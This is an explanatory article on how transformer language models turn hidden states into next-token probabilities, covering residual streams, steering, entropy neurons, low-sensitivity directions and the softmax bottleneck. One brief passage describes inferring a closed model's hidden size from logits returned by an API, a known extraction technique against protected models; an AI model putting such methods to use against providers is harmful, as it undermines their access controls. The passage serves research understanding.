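# Feature spaces in language models and how the next word is drawn from them

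## How does a language model get from text to a next word?

A large language model is a neural network that writes by extending a text one small piece at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every piece that could come next. A separate procedure picks one, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. Most large language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017.

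At each position in the text, the model holds a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Whatever the model has extracted from the passage must be encoded in that list, such as that the language is French, that a bracket is still open, or that a customer wants a refund. Researchers call these encoded properties features. The feature space of a layer is the space of all hidden states possible there, viewed as an arrangement of features. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study these spaces and try to explain a model's outputs from its internal computation.

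### Text becomes vectors

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks, or sometimes single bytes. Developers fix the vocabulary of possible tokens before training. One common way to build it, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches the intended size. Frequent words end up as one token and rare words as several. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a tokenizer with about 262,000 entries. The tokenizer splits numbers into single digits and can fall back on raw bytes, so it can encode any string.

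Each token has an identification number, which the model uses to look up a vector in a table. A vector is an ordered list of numbers. A vector of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow from the origin to a point, and the arithmetic is the same for vectors of thousands of numbers, though nobody can draw them.

Gemma 4 E4B, one of the smaller models in Google's Gemma family, shows the sizes involved. It is open-weight, so anyone can download its weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Enemray* (2026), a project that adapts the model to the Arabic dialect Hassaniya, lists 42 layers, vectors of d = 2,560 numbers, and a vocabulary of V = 262,144 tokens, or about a hundred tokens per dimension. This imbalance is typical. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 201,088 tokens for both models, and *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*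 (2026) reports 36 layers and 2,880 dimensions for the larger one, or about seventy tokens per dimension.

### Layers add to a running total

The layers then change these vectors, and they do it by addition. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, is a small network that works on each position separately. Both compute a vector and add it to what is already there. For layer ℓ, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step as

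h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the state after attention has made its addition. Applying this from the bottom up shows that the hidden state after any layer equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP parts up to that point. This running vector is the residual stream. Its additive form is the reason interpretability researchers like transformers: they can take a hidden state apart and ask what each component contributed.

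The formula is a simplification that omits the normalisation steps that rescale the vector along the way. For a fixed input, Barez and colleagues treat these steps as little more than a reweighting of the contributions. Some newer designs depart further from the formula. For example, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is a 40-layer network with a modified scheme for mixing the residual stream that expands the stream by a factor of four (DeepSeek, 2026). Results about the plain sum may need rework before they apply to such models.

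Attention lets the vector at one position hold information about a whole text. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case with the three tokens "refund", "order" and "please". At the last position, attention compares a vector for that position (the query) with a vector for each available position (the keys), and turns the degrees of match into weights. Here the weights are 31 percent for "refund", 44 percent for "order" and 25 percent for "please". Attention then uses these weights to average another set of vectors, the values, and adds the result to the stream. The hidden state at "please" now carries some information about refunds and orders. No position can draw on later ones. In Gemma 4 E4B, attention covers a window of only 512 tokens in 35 of the 42 layers, and can cover the full context of up to 131,072 tokens in the other seven.

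The MLP in the same model expands the 2,560 numbers at a position to 10,240, applies a nonlinear function, and shrinks the result back to 2,560. Much of the fact recall and computation of new features seems to happen in MLPs, while attention mostly moves information between positions. Researchers do not treat this division as strict.

### The last hidden state meets the vocabulary

After the final layer, the model uses only the hidden state at the last position, h, to predict the next token. The output layer holds a second table, the unembedding matrix W, with one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The model scores a token by taking the inner product of h with that token's row, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If the two lists are pictured as arrows, the inner product is large when the arrows are long and point the same way,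 zero when they are at right angles, and negative when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees.

In the toy example, d is 2 and h is (1.0, 0.5). Each of the four candidate tokens stands for something a customer-service program might do. The row for "look up the order" is (2.0, 1.0), so its score is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The row for "deny the request" is (−1.0, 0.0), so its score is −1.0. "Escalate the case" has a score of 1.35, which includes a small constant specific to that token, and "ask for clarification" has a score of 1.0. These scores are called logits. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one, here about 64 percent for "look up the order", 2 percent for "deny the request", 20 percent for "escalate the case" and 14 percent for "ask for clarification".

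A real model performs the same operation with an enormous table. For Gemma 4 E4B, W has 262,144 × 2,560 entries, or about 671 million numbers, and the computer must read all of them for every token it generates. At the usual precision of two bytes per number, that is about 1.3 gigabytes of data per token, calculated with the formula in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026).

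W is fixed after training, so a token's probability differs between texts only because h differs. Anything in the preceding text, such as grammar, topic, or an instruction from ten pages earlier, can affect the choice of the next token only through the d numbers of h.

### One token, then the next

The list of probabilities is the next-token distribution, and a sampling procedure selects one token from it. The simplest procedure always takes the most probable token. Others draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after sharpening or flattening the distribution with a temperature setting or removing the least likely tokens. The program appends the selected token to the text and repeats the process. It stores the attention keys and values of earlier positions, so ordinarily only the new position needs a full computation. The program stops when it selects a token reserved for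 stopping. Gemma 4 has two such tokens. The pretrained models use one that marks the end of a text, and the versions that serve as assistants use one that closes a turn in a conversation.

A model chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary, but the number of possible continuations grows quickly with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of just 20 tokens. No program could score them all, so the model generates one token at a time. Each choice affects the ones after it, so one unusual draw can change the rest of the text. In the toy case, a draw with a 14 percent probability makes the program ask the customer a question instead of opening the order database. Reasoning models use the same loop. In thinking mode, Gemma 4 generates a reasoning trace token by token before it generates the answer.

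### Where the weights come from

In pretraining, developers begin with random weights and adjust them on a huge amount of text. At each position, the model produces a next-token distribution, and the training program scores it with the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. In the toy example, the loss would be about 0.45 (with natural logarithms) if the right answer were "look up the order" and nearly 4 if it were "deny the request". The program averages the loss over all positions and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Features appear in the hidden states without anyone specifying them, because they help to lower the loss.

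Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant or a reasoner. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model continues to predict next tokens, but on example answers. Developers may then use direct preference optimization, which makes the better of two answers more probable relative to the worse one, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that, for instance, pass an automatic check. The order varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares pretrained and post-trained versions of models including OLMo 2, where reinforcement learning came last, and Apertus 1.5, where it came before the preference stage. Pretraining uses far more data than post-training. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, a fully open model, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts pretraining at 5.93 trillion tokens and post-training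 at 45 billion. The two differ less in training time. For the 32-billion-parameter version, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports about 47 days for pretraining and related stages and about 9 for post-training, and its developers later ran the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on a smaller set of processors. Post-training changes the weights, and therefore the distributions, but the model still gets from text to token by the steps described above.

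### What "feature" means

The word "feature" causes much confusion, which *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes to real disagreement about the level at which to analyse a network. The word can mean a human concept, such as "the colour red" or "this sentence is a question", or a direction in the hidden space. A direction can be written as a vector of length one, and the amount of it in a hidden state is the inner product of that vector and the state. For the toy state (1.0, 0.5), the amount along the direction (0, 1) is 0.5. If the amount along a direction rises and falls with the redness of what a text describes, that direction is a candidate for red.

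Many recent papers use "feature" in another sense, to mean a unit found by a tool, usually a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rewrite hidden states as sums of a few directions from a large list. Each direction in the list is a unit. Typically, a person or another model looks at the passages that activate a unit and then names it. The name can be wrong, as the title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) illustrates.

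Concepts, directions and units need not correspond to one another. A concept might have no single direction, and a model may rely on distinctions for which people have no word. Barez and colleagues deliberately leave the shape of a feature open, defining it as a geometric structure in the hidden space whose activation both predicts a concept and causally affects it. It is probably clearest to reserve "feature" for the encoded property itself, "feature direction" for a vector that tracks it, and "unit" for whatever a tool returns.

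### Steering

Testing the causal part of that definition requires an experiment. Suppose a researcher collects hidden states from French and English texts and finds a direction that separates them almost perfectly. The information is evidently there, but this correlation can't rule out that the direction follows accented letters rather than French itself, or that the later layers don't use it.

Steering means changing a hidden state during a run to see how the output changes. In the simplest version, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction v to the hidden state at some layer, so that h becomes h + αv, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If the model now continues an English text in French, the added vector caused it, since the text and everything else stayed the same. In the toy example, adding (−1.5, 1.5) to h gives (−0.5, 2.0). The score of "look up the order" drops from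 2.5 to 1.0, the score of "ask for clarification" rises from 1.0 to 1.75, and the probability of asking rises from 14 to 48 percent. In practice, researchers often intervene in a middle layer, so the later layers transform the altered state before W scores it.

In the best-known case, from 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a unit for the Golden Gate Bridge in their model Claude and pushed the model's hidden states in that unit's direction. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Claude then talked only about the bridge and even identified itself as the bridge. Related interventions include ablation, which removes a component from the hidden state, and patching, which copies in a state from a run on a different text. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents all three interventions as tests of a hypothesis about the model's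 mechanism.

Strong steering can produce hidden states that no ordinary text would produce, so the model's behaviour there may be weak evidence of how it normally works. Successful steering also does not show that the direction is the model's only representation of a concept. For example, researchers have found a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request, but Barez and colleagues point out that the model may also represent refusal in other places and other shapes.

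Two questions remain. The first is how the 2,560 numbers in the last hidden state determine 262,144 probabilities, and how a single word is then chosen using those probabilities. The second is how features are arranged in the hidden space, which has to represent every property the model uses, even though there are very likely many more properties than dimensions.

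## How does the output layer turn a hidden state into probabilities?

Three operations lie between the last layer and the probabilities: a normalisation, a multiplication by the unembedding matrix W, and the softmax.

Call the residual stream after the last layer r. GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of open models, normalise it with LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the d numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square:

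h_k = γ_k r_k / √(mean(r²) + ε)

Here k runs over the d coordinates, γ_k is a learned weight, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Since γ is fixed after training, researchers usually multiply it into W beforehand. The remaining operation only rescales r, so h has a length close to √d (about 51 when d is 2,560) however long r is.

The other two steps are

z_i = w_i · h

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

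Some designs add a constant b_i to each logit, though *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) notes that current models typically set it to zero. Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

### From a feature to a change in odds

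The odds of token i against token j are p_i / p_j. Both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels:

log(p_i / p_j) = z_i − z_j = (w_i − w_j) · h

No other token appears in this formula. Now add a times a direction v to h. The log-odds rise by a (w_i − w_j) · v, so the odds change by a factor:

new odds = old odds × exp(a (w_i − w_j) · v)

Increasing a feature with direction v in the hidden state h raises the probability of token i relative to token j when w_i has a larger inner product with v than w_j does. If the two inner products are equal, the feature does not change the tokens' relative odds. When h is a sum of several feature directions, each adds its own term to the log-odds, so their effects on the odds multiply.

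In this example, the text is "The weather today was cold and", the hidden state is h = (2, 1), with d = 2, and the vocabulary has four tokens. The exponentials of the four logits are about 20.1, 12.2, 2.7 and 0.14. Dividing each by their sum, 35.1, gives the probabilities. The last two columns show the result when h changes to (2, −1).

| Token | Vector | Logit at (2, 1) | Probability | Logit at (2, −1) | Probability |
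|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.572 | 1 | 0.270 |
| overcast | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.347 | 1.5 | 0.446 |
| windy | (0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.077 | 1 | 0.270 |
| sugary | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0.004 | −2 | 0.013 |

The move adds −2 times the direction (0, 1). The vectors of "grey" and "overcast" differ by (0, 0.5), so the odds of "grey" against "overcast" change by a factor of exp(−1), from about 1.65 to 0.61, making "overcast" the more likely of the two. The logit of "windy" stays at 1, but its probability more than triples because the logits of its two main competitors fall.

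A token's probability can fall while its logit rises. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) derives the slope of log p_i with respect to h as w_i − w̄, where w̄ is the average of all token vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. At h = (2, 1), this average is about (0.95, 0.75). A small step in the direction (0, 1) raises the logit of "overcast" by 0.5 times the step size, because the second entry of its vector is 0.5. The weighted average increase across all tokens is about 0.75 times the step size, so "overcast" becomes less likely. A feature that raises a token's logit therefore doesn't necessarily make the token more probable.

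These formulas are exact for changes to h. A change to r also changes the number that the normalisation divides by, and ignoring this can cause a large error. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) checked a common shortcut that estimates the effect of an attention head (one of the parallel units of an attention part) by multiplying the head's output by W while holding the divisor constant. In GPT-2 Small, the average error was 49 percent of the average size of the true effect. In a version they had fine-tuned to work without normalisation, the error was zero.

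### The hidden space divides into cells

Token i scores higher than token j wherever (w_i − w_j) · h is positive. The boundary between the two is flat, like a line in two dimensions or a plane in three, and has 2,559 dimensions when d is 2,560. The hidden states for which i scores highest lie on i's side of V − 1 such boundaries, one for each other token. They form a convex cell, which means that a straight line between any two points in the cell stays inside it. This is because the difference between two scores changes at a constant rate along a straight line, so if it is positive at both ends, it is positive everywhere between them.

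In the weather example, the move from (2, 1) to (2, −1) crosses the horizontal axis, which is the wall between "grey" and "overcast". Moving further down reaches another wall at (2, −2), beyond which "windy" scores highest. Without the constants b_i, every wall passes through the origin and the cells are wedges or cones.

Ma and Wolfinger prove that these cells form a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram. An ordinary Voronoi diagram assigns each point of a space to the nearest of several centres. The Laguerre version gives each centre a weight and subtracts it from the squared distance. For an output layer, the centre of token i is w_i/2 and its weight is b_i + |w_i|²/4, where |w_i| is the length of the vector. Expanding the square shows why:

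|h − w_i/2|² − |w_i|²/4 − b_i = |h|² − (w_i · h + b_i)

Since |h|² is the same for every token, the token with the highest logit has the smallest adjusted distance. At (2, 1), where |h|² is 5, the adjusted distance is 2 for "grey" and 2.5 for "overcast". Mabrok shows that if all token vectors had the same length and there were no constants, the cells would be ordinary Voronoi cells and the top token would be the one whose vector is nearest to h. In real models the lengths differ, so a token with a long vector can have the highest logit even at points nearer to another token's vector.

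Ma and Wolfinger then define a concept as a cell and a category as a union of cells, so "pet" would cover cells such as those of "dog", "cat" and "bird". A flat surface can always separate two cells, but not always two unions of cells. The definition seems too narrow for features in general, because a cell fixes only the top-scoring token, and two hidden states in the same cell can encode quite different things about the text. Training determines where the boundaries between cells lie, but the theorem holds for any W, even a table of random numbers, so the existence of cells is not evidence of learning.

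Hidden states seem to be spread across the walls without a gap. In six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, Mabrok measured the share of hidden states in which no token had a confident lead. This share grew roughly in proportion to the threshold for a confident lead, as one would expect if there were no gap.

### A longer h sharpens the distribution

Without the constants b_i, multiplying h by a positive number c multiplies every logit by c, which raises the odds between any two tokens to the power c. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the most likely token becomes more likely if c is above 1 and less likely if c is below 1. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 1/c has the same effect.

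Doubling the weather state to (4, 2) gives "grey" a probability of 0.721 and "overcast" 0.265. Halving it to (1, 0.5) gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.449, 0.349, 0.165 and 0.037. Entropy, −Σ p_i log p_i, measures how spread out a distribution is. With natural logarithms, it is 0.91 for the original state, 0.65 for the doubled one and 1.15 for the halved one. The maximum for four tokens is 1.39, when all are equally likely.

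The model can still adjust its confidence this way even though the final normalisation gives h a nearly constant length, because part of h can point in directions that W maps to zero. Suppose the weather model has a third coordinate, which is zero in every token vector, and the normalisation rescales every hidden state to length √5. The state (2, 1, 0) already has that length, so it doesn't change. If a late layer adds √15, about 3.87, in the third coordinate, the vector becomes twice as long, and the normalisation halves it to about (1, 0.5, 1.94). The third coordinate doesn't affect the output, so the result is the flatter distribution of the halved state. The addition lowers the model's confidence without favouring any token.

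### Neurons that adjust confidence

Real models do something very similar. A neuron here is one of the numbers in the expanded middle of an MLP. Each neuron has an output vector of d numbers, which the MLP multiplies by the neuron's current activation and adds to the residual stream. Researchers had noticed that some neurons in GPT-2's last layer have unusually long output vectors but almost no direct effect on the logits. This was odd because training penalises large weights and tends to shrink those that serve no purpose. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains what these "entropy neurons" do.

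The singular value decomposition of W finds d directions at right angles to one another and gives each a singular value, which is the size of the change in the logits as a whole when h moves one unit in that direction. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, the singular values drop close to zero from about the 755th on. Moving h along any of these last dozen or so directions therefore barely changes the logits, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those directions.

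To test whether entropy neurons act through the normalisation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed over 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the measurement with the normalisation's divisor fixed at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, fixing the divisor removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They also found entropy neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2 7B. There, ablating them changed the entropy of the output but seldom the top-ranked token.

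In a further experiment, the researchers took 100 tokens of web text and appended an exact copy. GPT-2 Small could predict most tokens in the copy with high confidence. When the researchers kept one entropy neuron from rising above its average activation over the original 100 tokens, entropy during the copy fell by up to 70 percent. The neuron therefore normally acts as a hedge. It raises loss slightly when a confident prediction is right and lowers it much more when the prediction is wrong, as after the token "Mes", which GPT-2 confidently but wrongly continued with "otherapy".

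Later work mostly supports this mechanism. When Baroni and colleagues removed all normalisation from GPT-2 Medium, ablating its three strongest entropy neurons no longer affected the loss. Average output entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the model became overconfident, with the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy growing from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper gives the first figure as 0.0019, but its confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020.) They suspect that losing these neurons' effect explains only part of the overconfidence.

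Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found the same mechanism in Gemma 2 2B, which uses RMSNorm. About 0.4 percent of the units in a sparse autoencoder trained on a late layer were strongly aligned with the ten directions to which W is least sensitive. Ablating one pair of these units lowered the entropy of the output, but much less when the researchers froze the divisor. Some other units in the same directions had hardly any effect on entropy, so models probably use these directions for other things too.

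Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama and Mistral models and found largely the same entropy neurons in both, with very similar weights. They conclude that these neurons can't explain why post-training changes a model's confidence. That conclusion seems a little hasty, because they compared only weights, and a neuron with unchanged weights can still be more or less active after post-training.

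The claim that entropy neurons leave the ranking of tokens unchanged is also only approximately true. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) tested models on prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" and always took the top-ranked token as the answer. The answer could match the prompt, the model's stored knowledge, or neither. Ablating the entropy neurons changed which of these it matched in 0.1 to 1 percent of cases, so the top-ranked token must have changed in those cases. Most of these changes were towards copying the prompt. In Llama-3-8B, 6.2 percent of the answers that had matched neither source switched to the prompt's answer, compared with 0.2 percent after ablating random neurons. Answers from stored knowledge hardly ever switched.

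### Small changes in the logits can decide a close race

The directions with small singular values also matter for the choice of word. The number of such directions depends on the cutoff. For GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues used the 12 with the smallest values, and Tighidet and colleagues used the smallest 40. Other researchers take the smallest 5 percent, which is 205 directions in a model with 4,096 dimensions.

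In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) studied the 5 percent of directions with the smallest singular values in ten models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each of 1,024 documents, he replaced the part of the final hidden state that lay in those directions with its average over other documents. He compared the effect with that of changes of the same length in random directions. The replacement moved the logits less than the random changes did, as the small singular values imply. Yet on average it changed the predicted distribution and the loss several times as much.

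The explanation lies in which tokens count. Let Δ_i be the change in the logit of token i. Xu measures the movement of the logits as

D = (1/V) Σ (Δ_i − Δ_j)²

where the sum runs over all pairs of tokens. For small changes, the shift in the predicted distribution (its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) is approximately

K ≈ ½ Σ p_i p_j (Δ_i − Δ_j)²

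D counts every pair of tokens equally, though nearly all pairs are of tokens with almost no chance of appearing. K weights each pair by the product of its probabilities, so only pairs of plausible tokens contribute much. Xu's example is "She poured the milk into the", where "cup" and "glass" might each have a probability of one half. Raising one of their logits by s and lowering the other by s gives D = 2s² and K ≈ s²/2. Doing the same to two implausible tokens gives the same D but a K of almost zero.

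Like D, a singular value weights all tokens equally, so a direction along which most of the vocabulary hardly varies gets a small singular value, even if "cup" and "glass" differ along it. Xu found that this is common. The 5 percent of directions with the smallest singular values held several times the 5 percent of the squared length of w_1 − w_2, the difference between the vectors of the two leading tokens, that an even spread would give.

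The effect is uneven. A tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss, and in some models, only about half of the documents showed a larger change in prediction from the replacement than from a random change. Xu also held the normalisation's divisor constant in the main comparison, so the effect takes a separate route from the one that entropy neurons use. The two findings are compatible because a model can have a few directions with almost no effect on W's output, and next to them a wider band that has little effect on the vocabulary as a whole but helps decide between the last two candidates.

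Earlier layers use the band for yet another purpose. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) took the parts of the hidden states that lay in the last 5 percent of directions and shuffled them among the positions of a text. They did this in layers 20 to 23 of Qwen3-8B. When a passage contained an inserted false fact, the model ranked the passage's answer above the true one in 88 percent of cases before the shuffle and 22 percent after it. Shuffling a different set of directions, chosen to do equal damage to ordinary prediction, left the figure at 81 percent. Answers to yes-or-no questions from stored knowledge hardly changed. The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where the share of cases in which the passage's answer ranked higher fell from 83 to 65 percent.

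A change δ to the final hidden state changes the logits by exactly Wδ, so changes in some directions barely affect the logits. Attention and MLP components have their own weight matrices and can still use those directions. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* concludes that tests that measure only outputs, such as benchmarks and preference scores, can miss computation in those directions.

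### Token frequency and shared tables

Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that adjust confidence by changing the logits directly. When a model is very uncertain about the next token, a sensible fallback is to predict each token about as often as it occurs in text generally. They could compute these frequencies for Pythia 410M because its training data are public. The less confident the model was, the closer its output came to these frequencies.

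Some last-layer neurons, called token-frequency neurons, raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency f_i. Adding c log f_i to every logit multiplies the odds of token i against token j by (f_i / f_j)^c. If "grey" were ten times as frequent as "overcast", a c of 0.1 would raise the odds of "grey" against "overcast" by about 26 percent. These neurons can therefore change the ranking of tokens, unlike an ideal entropy neuron. One of them brought Pythia's output closer to the overall frequencies by making common tokens less likely, which suggests that the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often.

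In many models, W is also the table that turns input tokens into vectors, an arrangement called weight tying. This saves the memory a second table would need. But if the layers added nothing, the hidden state would still point along the vector of the token just read. With token vectors of equal length, that token would get the highest score and the model would repeat it, so the layers have to move the state from that token's cell into another.

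## Which next-word distributions are out of the model's reach?

The output layer computes V logits from the d numbers of h. In Gemma 4 E4B, V is 262,144 and d is 2,560, so the logits cannot all vary independently, and most distributions over the vocabulary correspond to no hidden state. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) named this limit in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. They worked with recurrent networks, the standard design before transformers, but their argument uses only the multiplication by W and the softmax, so it also applies to transformers.

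### The rank limit

Take N texts and stack their final hidden states as the rows of a matrix H, which then has N rows and d columns. The logits for all N texts form the matrix

Z = H Wᵀ

with N rows and V columns. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of its rows from which one can build all the others by scaling and adding. Every row of Z is a weighted sum of the d rows of Wᵀ, with the entries of h as weights, so the rank of Z is at most d.

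The softmax turns logits into log-probabilities by subtracting log Σ_j exp(z_j), which is a single number for each text. Subtracting a constant from each row raises the rank by at most one. If log P is the matrix of log-probabilities, then

rank(Z) ≤ d

rank(log P) ≤ d + 1

Let A be the matrix of true log-probabilities for a language in which every token has a nonzero probability after every text. If the rank of A is greater than d + 1, the model gets the distribution wrong for at least one text, however large the network below the output layer is.

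Nobody knows the true A, so such a high rank remains a hypothesis. Yang and colleagues support it by pointing out how much the next word depends on context. For example, "Korea" is likely after "north" in an article on international politics but unlikely in a textbook on American domestic history. They also argue that a rank of a few hundred would mean that people could build every meaning from a few hundred basic ones, and that linguists know of no such set. The second argument seems weak, since the basic rows of a matrix need not correspond to meanings a linguist would recognise.

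The same limit lets outsiders infer a closed model's hidden size, d. Anyone who can recover the logits for enough prompts can count how many of these logit vectors are linearly independent, and the count stops growing at d. *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs* describes how Finlayson and colleagues did this in 2024 with models whose providers reveal token probabilities and let users bias them.

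### Equations that hold in every text

For a fixed W, the limit takes the form of equations that the probabilities satisfy whatever the text is. Choose one number a_i for each token so that the numbers add up to zero and Σ a_i w_i is zero as well. Then, for every h,

Σ a_i log p_i = 0

A vocabulary of V tokens has at least V − d − 1 independent equations of this kind. That makes 259,583 for an output layer of Gemma 4 E4B's size, and one for the weather example, with its four tokens and two dimensions:

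3 log p(grey) + 4 log p(windy) = 6 log p(overcast) + log p(sugary)

Both sides change together when h changes, so no hidden state can give "grey" and "windy" 45 percent each and the other two words 5 percent each. That would make the left side far larger than the right.

Words with related meanings produce more natural cases. Chang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word Distribution*, mention the vectors of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", which form a parallelogram. If the parallelogram were exact, the difference between "king" and "queen" would equal the difference between "man" and "woman", and every text would satisfy

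p(king) × p(woman) = p(queen) × p(man)

Suppose a story has only two characters, a king and a woman, and each is equally likely to come next. The equation then forces the model to give "queen" and "man" together at least as much probability as "king" and "woman" together. Real token vectors satisfy the equation only approximately, and a long enough h can amplify small deviations, so the constraint is softer in practice.

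Yang and colleagues proposed a mixture of softmaxes as a remedy. The model computes several hidden states for the same text, turns each into a distribution, and takes a weighted average of the probabilities. One state can favour "king" and another "woman", and the average can give each a probability of about one half. Averaging the hidden states instead wouldn't help, because the result is another hidden state under the same limit. Averaging the probabilities avoids the limit on rank because the logarithm of the average isn't a linear function of the hidden states.

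On the Penn Treebank, a small corpus of news text, the mixture lowered the perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of a strong recurrent model from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. That fits the hypothesis that language has a high rank. But the gain may not come from rank alone, because a mixture also gives the model a convenient way to represent a choice, such as one between two topics. Yang and colleagues count this among its advantages.

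### Tokens that can never rank first

If the weather vocabulary had a fifth token, "drizzly", with the vector (0.75, 0.5), that vector would be the midpoint between the vectors of "grey" and "windy". The logit of "drizzly" would then always be the average of their logits, which can't exceed the larger of the two. A program that always takes the most probable token would never write "drizzly", even after a text that describes only drizzle.

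The probability of "drizzly" also can't exceed one third, because it equals √(p(grey) × p(windy)), which is never more than half the sum of those two probabilities. A program that draws the next word at random can still pick "drizzly", but the model can't give it a probability close to 1.

By the same reasoning, a token cannot score higher than all the others if its vector lies in their convex hull, meaning that it is a weighted average of their vectors with nonnegative weights that add up to one. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A token outside the hull of the others can always rank first, because a flat surface separates it from them, and a hidden state perpendicular to that surface and pointing toward the token's side gives it the highest score. If a model adds constants b_i to the logits, a large constant can let a token inside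 the hull rank first.

Trained models seem to have few such tokens. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, who showed that some orderings of tokens are unreachable when d is smaller than V, but seldom found the problem in language models. This is plausible because a vector is inside the hull only if other vectors surround it on every side, and in thousands of dimensions there are many directions in which it could extend beyond the others.

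### The most likely tokens are mostly safe

Two dimensions are enough to keep every token's vector outside the hull of the others. Godey and Artzi prove that with suitable token vectors and d = 2, a model can give the most likely token of every text its correct probability, to any precision, for a vocabulary of any size V. Their construction places the token vectors at different points on a circle of radius 1 and aims h at the desired token. Lengthening h raises that token's probability from 1/V towards 1, so some length gives the correct value.

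Suppose the vocabulary is "north", "east", "south" and "west", with the vectors (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 0). No hidden state can give 70 percent to "north" and 30 percent to "south", because with these vectors p(north) × p(south) always equals p(east) × p(west). For example, the hidden state (0, 1.63) gives "north" 70 percent, but it also gives "east" and "west" 13.7 percent each, and "south" only 2.7 percent.

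The proof shows what is possible in principle. With 262,144 tokens evenly spaced on a circle, neighbours are so close that h would need a length of about 3.5 billion to make the desired token 2.7 times as likely as either neighbour. No practical model could work like this. More dimensions make the task much easier and also let the model control more than one token's probability.

Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, derive bounds showing that even a random output matrix W can produce accurate probabilities for the m most likely tokens, for rather large m. They support this with tests on random and trained matrices, and also derive an upper limit on how many probabilities any trained matrix can specify.

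A rough argument shows why this works. Fixing the logits of m tokens gives m equations for the d numbers in h, which normally have a solution when m is no larger than d. But this h may also give a high logit to an unwanted token. If the token vectors are random and have length one, and h is a sum of m of them, the chosen tokens have logits near 1. The other logits are scattered around zero with a typical size of √(m/d). With V tokens, the largest of these is about √(2 m ln V / d), which is below 1 when m is less than d / (2 ln V). Lengthening h then moves nearly all the probability to the chosen tokens. For 2,560 dimensions and 262,144 tokens, this estimate (not Basri and Jacobs's bound) gives a limit of about 100 chosen tokens.

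Solving such equations exactly involves inverting a different matrix for every text, which a network probably doesn't do. *neural networks learn bloom filters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a toy network with one hidden layer that learned a method that takes less computation. The network was trained to spread probability evenly over a few given tokens from a vocabulary much larger than its width. It assigned each token a small, random-looking set of dimensions. The hidden layer marked every dimension assigned to at least one given token, and each token's logit measured how many of its own dimensions were marked.

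This method closely resembles a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for testing set membership that never rejects a member but occasionally accepts a non-member. The toy network's rare errors were also false positives, in which an extra token shared the probability with the correct ones because all its dimensions happened to be marked. The author stresses that there is no evidence that large language models use this method, but the toy network does show that training can find a workable solution in at least one simple case.

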